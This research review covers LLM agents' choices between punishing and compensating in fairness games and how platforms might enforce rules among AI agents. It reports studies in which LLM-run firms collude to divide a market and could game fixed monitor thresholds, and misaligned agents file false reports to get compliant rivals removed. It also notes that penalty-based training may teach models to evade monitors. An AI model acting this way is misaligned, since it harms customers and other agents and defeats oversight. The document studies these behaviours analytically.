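Existing experiments mostly use points or imaginary dollars. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), for example, agents received $10 for accepting a division and less for punishing the allocator, but the money existed only in the prompt. Such costs can still influence a model's choices. If raising the cost of a response doesn't change the model's choices, however, the model is in effect giving up nothing, and the results are more like ratings of what ought to happen than decisions to make a sacrifice.

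Giving up part of a compute budget limits what an agent can do. Researchers could give an agent 50 tool calls to finish a programming task, let it give up 10 to punish or compensate someone, and check whether it still finishes the task. Letting the agent spend a principal's money instead is closer to how companies use agents, but a refusal is harder to interpret because the agent may be protecting its principal. One version of the prompt should therefore say that the principal approves of spending on either response.

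### Varying the story and the stakes

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, show how much a model's choices can depend on how a game is described. They had ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, play a dictator game. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 44% of the money when the prompt labelled it "Player A", but about 16% when the prompt described a pot to divide "between us". It offered about 1% when advising Player A. The advisor prompt also included a reminder that Player A wanted as many points as possible, which may explain the 1% figure better than the change of role does.

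Cook and colleagues also kept the payoffs but changed the story. OLMo 2 recommended giving away about 53% of the money when it was advising a player, but an average of only about 6% and 22% in two versions about a landlord reducing a tenant's rent. The two Llama 4 models offered nothing when the decision became a discount on foreign currency. Cook and colleagues suggest that the new stories change the answers partly by keeping models from recalling research on the dictator game. The different answers may also be reasonable, since giving a currency buyer a discount is not the same as sharing a windfall with a partner.

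A model could likewise recognise the third-party punishment game and repeat what it has read about people. The test should therefore use many stories, such as a manager dividing a bonus, flatmates sharing a refund or software agents dividing computing credits, and offer all four menus with each story.

The test should also vary the amount of money. In the IZA discussion paper *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models with stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. In the earlier experiment they copied, people in India offered a smaller share in the ultimatum game as the stakes rose. Only one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, showed the same steady decline. The shares offered by the other nine either changed little or went up and down, so a test with $100 might give a different answer from one with $1,000. Cook and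 colleagues found that the amount had almost no effect in their smaller models, which is a reason to check each model separately.

Repeating an instruction can change a model's response. Seven of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game when Polachek and colleagues added "Respond as if you are human" near the end of the prompt, even though the prompt in their appendix already opened with almost the same words.

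*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) describes moral judgments that changed when the label "Case 1" was changed to "(A)". Researchers should therefore randomise the order and labels of the options, use neutral phrases such as "lower Mark's amount", and vary which option appears in any sample answer. They should also leave out questions about emotions, because such questions made models punish more.

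### Repeated answers are not separate subjects

Polachek and colleagues gave each prompt to each model 150 times and analysed the answers as independent observations. Like Li and Shirado's 100 answers, these do not come from different people, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating them as if they did makes results look too precise. Repeating a prompt gives a better estimate of how the model answers that prompt, but does not show how the model would answer a different one.

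Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If researchers use n prompts and ask each one K times, the variance of the average is

(V + W/K) / n

where V is the variance between prompts and W is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. Asking more often reduces only W/K. Writing more prompts reduces both parts.

Suppose a model compensates in 60% of trials, and its rate varies between stories with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. V is then 0.09 and W is 0.15.

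| Design | Total answers | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 stories, 25 answers each | 1,000 | ±9.6 points |
| 40 stories, 1,000 answers each | 40,000 | ±9.3 points |
| 80 stories, 25 answers each | 2,000 | ±6.8 points |

Treating the first 1,000 answers as independent would give a margin of only ±3 points. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives a standard correction, which is to divide the number of answers by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ (rho) measures how similar those answers are. In this example, ρ is 0.375 and the divisor is 10, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 100 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts and estimates that they were worth about 1,716 independent responses.

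Rewording a story or changing its amounts does not create an independent prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster, and the observer test should group each story with its variants and answers in the same way. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual clustering corrections, but Lin warns that no single number is safe for every design.

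To calculate an interval for displacement, researchers with 60 stories can draw 60 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the measure. Each time they draw a story, they include its answers on every menu, which preserves the comparison between menus. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The same method works for the indifference ratio.

Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, would not solve the problem. A model that compensates the victim in 55% of trials might do so every time at a temperature of zero, which would make a slight preference look absolute. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

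These intervals describe one model. For a claim about models in general, Lin treats each model as one unit, so a test of five models has a sample size of five. If the observers talk to one another, copies of the same model are no longer independent observations. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) found in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* that 30 rounds of conversation changed copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire. They count each group of eight copies as one observation.

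### A hypothetical result

The numbers below are invented to show what one model might do across 60 stories. Each rate has a margin of error of about 8 points.

| Condition | Compensate | Punish | Restitution | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish or keep, 1:3 | – | 90% | – | 10% |
| Compensate or keep, 1:3 | 86% | – | – | 14% |
| All three, both at 1:3 | 72% | 20% | – | 8% |
| All three plus restitution | 21% | 6% | 66% | 7% |
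| Compensation 1:1, punishment 1:3 | 50% | 38% | – | 12% |
| Compensation 1:0.5, punishment 1:3 | 36% | 51% | – | 13% |
| Both at 1:1 | 62% | 25% | – | 13% |
| Both at 1:1, fine goes to Ana | 46% | 41% | – | 13% |
| Even split, both at 1:3 | 31% | 2% | – | 67% |

This model prefers compensation when both responses are equally effective, although it looks extremely punitive on the first menu. Displacement is (90 − 20) / 90, or 78%. The model would choose compensation and punishment equally often if punishment were about four times as effective, so the indifference ratio is about 4.

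The model compensates in 72% of cases after an unfair split, but it also gives Rick money in 31% of cases after an even split. The difference of 41 points is therefore a better estimate of how much unfairness increases compensation. The same difference for punishment is 18 points. The model doesn't seem especially reluctant to take money from Mark, since it usually chooses restitution when it can, and compensation's lead falls from 37 points to 5 when the fine goes to Ana instead of disappearing. Much of its preference for compensation at 1:1 therefore seems to come from a dislike of waste. To confirm this, the researchers would need to check that the model does not also fine Mark for Ana's benefit after an even split.

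The table would not show that the model feels sympathy for Rick, or that it would make the same choices with its principal's money. It also could not show that the model favours compensation more strongly than people do, because Van Doorn and colleagues' participants mostly read about a single $80–$20 split and could not choose restitution. A fair comparison would require people to respond to the same 60 stories and menus.

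## Repair or penalties when AI systems police other agents

Suppose Mark and Rick each send a software agent to divide 100 computing credits on a platform where a third AI system enforces the rules. Mark's agent keeps 80 and leaves Rick's with 20. The language models tested so far readily punish when that is their only way to respond, but this does not make punishing a good policy. The right response depends on what enforcement is meant to achieve.

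### Four jobs of enforcement

Deterrence makes violations unprofitable, so fewer agents commit them. Containment limits what a violator can do. Repair makes up the victim's loss. Return to good standing restores a violator's access, or other agents' trust in it, once there is reason to expect it to behave better.

Punishing a person often serves several of these purposes at once. A prison sentence serves as a threat beforehand, confines the prisoner and ends on a set date, although it gives the victim nothing. These purposes are easier to separate in software. A platform can shut out an agent that no threat would deter, and it can pay Rick's agent 30 credits without knowing which agent took them.

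| Response | Deterrence | Containment | Repair | Return to good standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | If the agent or its operator minds losing money | Only if the agent runs out of money it needs | No | After payment, if the rules allow it |
| Suspension | If the agent or its operator minds losing access | Yes | No | When the suspension ends |
| Payment from a fund | No | No | Yes | No |
| Restitution | If collection is certain or the amount exceeds the gain | Only if the agent runs out of money it needs | Yes | Perhaps, if others consider the debt settled |

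A fine works as a penalty only if somebody cares about it, but a suspension stops an agent from dividing credits even if nobody cares, because the agent loses access.

### Why a penalty may not deter an AI agent

Fines and prison deter people because people want money and freedom. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that an AI agent need not value either. Mark's agent values credits only as far as its training and instructions lead it to. If it can still finish the task Mark gave it after a fine, the fine gives it no reason to behave differently.

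An agent may also forget the penalty. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes rules for a knowledge base that AI agents write and review together. Many such agents keep no memory between interactions, so they cannot learn from past punishment, though they could still respond to a threat that they read before acting. Johnson adds that agents lose little socially when a platform bans an identity. A ban may achieve very little if an operator can easily register the same agent under a new name.

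In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, punishment did not increase cooperation. Groups of four agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so contributing it helped the group but left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. In one condition, agents could then spend tokens to punish each other, and each token spent took three from the target.

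| Players | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in earlier experiments | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.2 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | −2.0 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

Nobody could contribute more than 20 tokens, and most of the models already contributed too much to raise their contributions by 12 tokens, as humans did. But this limit cannot explain why contributions fell. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

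This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks. Three of the models tended to punish high contributors, which gave everyone a reason to contribute less. Penalties aimed at the wrong agents would not deter people either. But contributions also fell slightly in the largest model, which did not tend to punish high contributors. The models also seemed to respond little to events in the game. Their contributions usually stayed level or rose over the ten rounds, whereas people's fell, and even the largest model rarely gave less when told it was the final round. All six models belong to one older family, so more capable models might respond differently.

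### How penalties can still work

The platform can deal with forgetting by keeping the record itself. Johnson recommends sanctioning agents by limiting their access, which the platform enforces whether or not the agent remembers the sanction. For example, Mark's agent could lose the right to divide credits for a week. Such limits contain the agent regardless of its values.

A developer can also use penalties in training. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, suggest using the warnings, fines and recoveries that a system records as feedback for later training. A penalty would then change the model's parameters instead of being stored in its memory. They have not tested this. The obvious risk is that training would reward whatever reduces penalties, so the model could learn to make unfair divisions that the monitor misses instead of fair ones.

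The third possibility is to make the operator pay. If Mark loses money whenever his agent divides credits unfairly, he has a reason to change its instructions or use a different model, even if the agent itself doesn't care about money. Holding operators responsible has some legal precedent. In a 2024 Canadian case, a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

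The platform first has to find Mark. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes registering every agent to an identified person or company. It also warns that strict liability, which makes an operator pay even without fault, could discourage people from using agents at all if operators have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Mark also needs some control over what his agent does. If he cannot predict or prevent its unfair divisions, his only way to avoid the fine may be to stop using it.

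### Fines and suspensions in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether penalties could stop AI agents from colluding. In their simulation, two firms run by language models sold the same two goods. Each round, the firms chose how much of each good to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. They could earn more by dividing the market, each concentrating on a different good. Customers then paid more because they had less choice of supplier.

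The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, nothing restrained the firms. In the second, their prompts contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program looked for signs of collusion in public market data, such as each firm specialising in one good. The program used fixed thresholds and no language model. A second program then applied penalties in steps:

- **Warning:** a public notice with no financial cost.
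- **Fine:** 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200.
- **Suspension:** no production for a fixed number of rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expired over time. A fined firm could also regain its standing by competing normally again, and two consecutive rounds of recovery earned it a credit that could lower its fine by one step.

As in the human game, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain to deter a violation. Suppose collusion raises a firm's profit from $800 to $1,000 a round. A fine of 35% of that $1,000 takes $350, so it deters collusion if the firm expects to pay it at least 57% of the time. With a 75% fine, the necessary probability falls to 27%, and with a 100% fine it falls to 20%.

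The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each pair of firms used either the same model or two different ones. Each condition had 90 runs, and the researchers rated collusion in each run from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| | No restraint | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of collusion | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs at level 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
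| Runs at level 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Penalties reduced average collusion in all six combinations of models. The written ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. The researchers designed the firms to maximise profit, so losing profit could influence them even if a language model has no natural interest in money. This is a fairly good answer to Kolt's objection, at least for agents whose operators give them a financial goal.

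Whether the fines themselves produced the change is less clear. Each round, firms in the penalty condition also read a notice about what the programs were monitoring, whether the firm was under review and how it could recover, while the written ban stayed the same throughout. Some of the improvement may have come from this regular feedback, which a condition with the same notices but no fines could test. The detection program and the collusion ratings also relied on some of the same measures, so a firm that learned to avoid the patterns they measured would look more competitive even if it kept prices high in another way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds.

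Across the 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It rejected 244 requests for suspension because the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough. With so few suspensions, containment can explain little of the result. The threat of fines did not prevent every violation, since the system issued nearly five fines per run. Firms seem to have changed their behaviour partly after the system penalised them.

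Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use "restorative" to describe the ways a violator can return to good standing, but none of the listed sanctions compensates overcharged customers. The system granted 30 credits, and firms used 24 of them. The main comparison did not include a version with penalties and no way back to good standing, so it cannot show whether the chance to recover made firms more willing to comply.

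### When agents abuse the enforcement system

A platform that relies on agents to report each other may also receive false reports. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied this problem in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, using simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. Agents competed for rewards over 15 rounds under rules such as a ban on deceptive claims about products. They could report violations to the platform, which might then remove the accused agent for the rest of the simulation.

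Half the agents were well behaved and half were misaligned. In some runs, Ye and Steinhardt had trained the misaligned agents on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the simulations. In others, they used prompts that encouraged these agents to win at all costs or misuse the reporting system.

The simplest system removed every reported agent. Misaligned agents used it to remove competitors who had followed the rules, even when neither their training nor their prompts had suggested this. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the system removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as violators. In the fishery, the agents trained on unrelated bad data mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt think this was also self-interested, because removing agents that overfished protected the fish stock that everyone depended on.

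False reports harm innocent agents and also undermine deterrence, because a penalty deters violations only if agents can make it less likely by following the rules. If the platform removes compliant agents as often as violators, a harsher penalty won't deter violations.

Ye and Steinhardt tried several remedies. One had a small language model check each report before the platform acted. Another also removed any agent whose report the checker rejected. The remaining two estimated how reliable each agent's reports were. A reliable agent's report could trigger a check by itself, while an unreliable agent's report carried less weight. If v is the number of accurate reports an agent has made and f the number of false ones, the simpler estimate is

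reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts at 2/3. An agent can offset false reports with accurate ones under this formula, so Ye and Steinhardt also tested a version in which each false report counts more than the last. In one example, the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9.

| False reports | Reliability, simple | Accurate reports needed to return to 2/3 | Reliability, escalating | Accurate reports needed to return to 2/3 |
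|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

To compare the systems, Ye and Steinhardt scored how well each one removed violators while leaving well-behaved agents alone. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. These are the results for agents trained on unrelated bad data:

| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
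|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove the author of a rejected report | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability estimates, simple | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability estimates, escalating | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Ye and Steinhardt tested twelve combinations of simulation and misaligned agent, and the escalating system ranked first or second in eleven. Removing agents whose reports were rejected worked best in five, all with prompts that encouraged abuse of the reporting system. But this rule did worse than chance in the chatbot column above. It could remove a well-behaved agent after one honest mistake or one error by the checker.

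The escalating penalties in this study reduce false reporters' influence over the platform. They work even if an agent has no preferences or memory, because the platform can give its reports less weight. The study is therefore good evidence that penalties can contain bad agents. It provides little evidence on deterrence, since the scores measure which agents the platform removed, not whether the others behaved better to avoid removal. The study also divides agents sharply into good and bad, which makes the problem simpler than it would be on a real platform.

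Removed agents could not return in these simulations. Johnson's proposal would give agents a way to return by reducing the weight of old evidence over time. An agent's reputation is its good outcomes as a share of all its outcomes, with both the good and bad counts starting at 1. An agent with counts of 5 good and 15 bad has a reputation of 0.25. At the rate in Johnson's simulation, 100 inactive rounds would shrink both counts by about 63% but leave the reputation at 0.25, so an agent cannot improve it just by waiting. Ten new good outcomes would then raise it to 0.68, compared with 0.50 if the old evidence had kept its full weight. Johnson's simulation did not apply the proposed sanctions, so their effect on agents remains unknown.

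### When the offender pays the victim

An offender might also regain trust by repaying the victim. *From Apology to Action* tested four models in a prisoner's dilemma where players tried to get as few penalty points as possible. The prompt told a model that it had just exploited a cooperative partner, leaving itself with 0 points and the partner with 10. The model could apologise and take on some of the partner's penalty points. Both players, who were copies of the same model, then saw the offender's decision and chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

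All four models apologised every time, but they differed in how often they paid and in what happened next:

| Model | Paid the victim | Average payment | Both cooperated after a payment | Both cooperated after an apology alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 points | 29 of 29 | Only one case |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 points | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 points | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
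| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 points | 1 of 30 | No cases |

Gemini's results are the most encouraging for restitution. The offender always cooperated after apologising, but the victim usually cooperated only if it had also received a payment. With Claude, cooperation was less common after a payment than after an apology alone, and the paying offender exploited or defected again in 9 of 14 cases. Mistral's victims almost never cooperated, even though the offender had paid every time.

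The models chose when to pay, so payments may not have caused these differences. For example, Gemini might have paid when its partner was already more likely to cooperate. An experiment that set payments at random could test this. Paying also had few consequences for the models, since the game ended after the next choice and the points affected nothing else.

Most payments did not fully cover the victim's loss. If both players had cooperated, each would have received 2 points in two versions of the game and 5 in the third, so the victim lost 8 points or 5. The average payments were between 3.5 and 5. Fuller repayment might have persuaded more victims to cooperate. But Claude's behaviour is a reason not to restore an agent's standing just because it has paid. Repayment helps the victim immediately, but only the offender's later behaviour can show whether it has changed.

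### How much restitution is needed to deter

Restitution could both compensate the victim and penalize the violator, who pays it. To deter violations, though, the amount has to reflect how often the platform collects it.

Mark's agent gains 30 credits by keeping 80 instead of 50. Suppose the platform tries to make it pay 30 to Rick's agent but succeeds only half the time. Mark's agent then pays 15 on average and keeps 65, which is still better than 50. To remove the gain, the platform has to raise the payment to 60. Mark's agent then finishes with 80 half the time and 20 the other half, for an average of 50. In general, the payment must be at least the gain divided by the probability of collecting the payment.

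If the platform gave all 60 credits to Rick's agent, the agent would end up with 80, when a fair division would have given it 50. Rick could then profit from his agent being a victim. The platform could instead give the agent 30, which restores the fair outcome, and put the other 30 into a fund for victims whose violators do not pay.

The extra payments happen to equal the unpaid losses. If the platform collects half the time, there is one unpaid victim for every violator who pays, and the extra 30 covers that victim's loss. If it collects a quarter of the time, the payment is 120, which leaves 90 for three unpaid victims. The fund can always pay everyone who can prove a loss, as long as violators can afford the higher amounts.

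An agent that has only 80 credits cannot pay a fine of 120. As in the human game, taking everything it has deters it only if the chance of being penalized is at least 37.5%. Making Mark responsible for the fine would allow a larger one, because he probably has more than 80 credits. The platform could also require a deposit from him before his agent takes part. A deposit makes the fine easier to collect and discourages him from replacing a banned agent with a copy under a new name, since each copy would need its own deposit.

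### Paying for losses that agents stage

A fund that compensates victims can attract agents that pretend to be victims. Suppose one owner secretly controls both the agent that divides the credits and the agent that receives them. The fund can provide 3 credits of computing for each credit it spends, perhaps because it buys unused capacity cheaply. The two agents stage an 80–20 split, and the fund spends 20 credits to raise the receiver's total to 80, equal to the divider's.

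| Response to the staged split | Dividing agent | Receiving agent | Owner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Fund spends 20 at 1:3 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Restitution of 30 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Restitution of 60, half of it to the fund | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Fine of 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The owner gains 60 credits from a division that harmed nobody. At a 1:1 ratio, the owner would still gain the fund's 20 credits, so a lower ratio makes staging such divisions less profitable but doesn't prevent it. Ordinary restitution only moves credits between the owner's two agents, and the owner loses credits if the violator pays more than the victim receives.

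A fund could investigate claims and confiscate everything from agents it catches. If it catches a fraction a of staged claims, an owner who stages one receives 160 × (1 − a) on average, compared with 100 for doing nothing. The fund would have to catch at least 37.5% of staged claims to make staging unprofitable. A registry like the one Blycha and colleagues propose could help the fund detect when both agents in a claim have the same owner, though two owners could still work together and share the proceeds.

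### Wrong penalties and wrong payments

Even without fraud, the enforcement system will make mistakes. Suppose Mark's agent divided the credits 50–50, but a faulty record shows that it kept 80. The platform can spend 10 credits to impose a penalty of 30 or make a payment of 30, or it can order restitution of 30 at no cost to itself.

| Mistaken response | Mark's agent | Rick's agent | Cost to the platform |
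|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Payment from the platform | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Restitution | 20 | 80 | 0 |

A wrong penalty takes 30 credits from an innocent party and helps nobody. A wrong payment wastes the platform's money but leaves Mark and Rick each with at least their fair share. Wrong restitution harms Mark's agent as much as a wrong penalty, and it also rewards Rick if his agent made a false claim. A wrong penalty or payment costs the platform 10 credits, but wrong restitution costs it nothing, so restitution gives the platform the least financial reason to avoid errors.

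False accusations can be common even when the detector seems accurate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 divisions are unfair, and the platform flags 80% of the unfair ones and 5% of the fair ones. It correctly flags 80 divisions and wrongly flags 45, so 36% of the agents it accuses are innocent. Penalties of 30 credits each would cost those innocent agents 1,350 credits, while payments of 30 to the supposed victims would cost them nothing. In both cases, the platform would spend 450 credits on its 45 mistakes, or 10 credits each.

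Successful deterrence makes this problem worse. If only 10 divisions in 1,000 are unfair, the same detector makes about 50 false accusations and 8 correct ones. A platform that has nearly eliminated unfairness would therefore need much better evidence before punishing anyone.

False accusations also reduce the incentive to comply. With this detector, being unfair raises the chance of a penalty from 5% to 80%, a difference of 75 percentage points, so a penalty must be at least 40 credits to cancel a gain of 30. If the detector wrongly flagged half of all fair divisions, the penalty would have to be at least 100 credits, which is more than Mark's agent has.

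A wrong penalty also matters more when the platform cannot reverse it. The platform can refund a fine with interest, but it cannot undo a deadline that an agent missed while suspended. Permanent removal, as in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, would be worse still. However, waiting for certainty can allow more harm when a violation is continuing, so a short suspension may be reasonable on evidence that would not justify a large fine.

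### Choosing between repair, penalties and restitution

Repair is the only response whose benefit does not depend on the violator. Rick's agent gets its 30 credits back even if nobody can identify Mark's agent or Mark's agent would ignore any penalty. This makes repair attractive when a malfunction caused the harm. Johnson's proposal treats broken agents separately from adversarial ones, and fining a broken agent would not fix it. Repair works best when money can make up the loss, the platform can verify claims, and violations are rare enough for compensation to be affordable.

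But a platform that only pays victims leaves Mark's agent free to take 30 credits from somebody else. Penalties are easier to justify when violations are likely to continue or when money cannot undo the harm, such as when an agent publishes private information or depletes a fishery. Suspension is usually safer if the platform doubts that the agent can be deterred. Fines make more sense when an identifiable operator will pay them and can change the agent's behaviour. Both require reliable evidence and may provoke retaliation. The small models in the public goods study barely punished more after being punished themselves, but agents with better memories might.

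Restitution is the most economical option when feasible, because the same payment helps the victim and takes away the violator's gain. It also prevents an owner from profiting by staging losses between its own agents. However, the platform has to identify the violator, verify the victim's loss and collect the money, and it has to charge more than the loss if it often fails to collect. Requiring a deposit from operators would make this easier, but the platform would still need a fund to compensate victims when the violator is unknown or has no money.

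A platform can also use different responses for different purposes instead of relying on one. It could briefly suspend Mark's agent, pay Rick's agent 30 credits from a fund and recover 60 from Mark. Mark's agent could then return with limited access until it had made enough fair divisions. However, each step adds another opportunity for mistakes and abuse.

None of the studies described here directly compares penalties with repair. A good first test would run three versions of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market. One would keep the existing fines, a second would pass the fines on to overcharged customers, and a third would compensate customers without fining the firms. The first two should deter collusion equally well, because a firm loses the same amount wherever the money goes. If firms colluded more in the third version than with no enforcement, that would suggest that compensation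 had made the agents more willing to cause harm.
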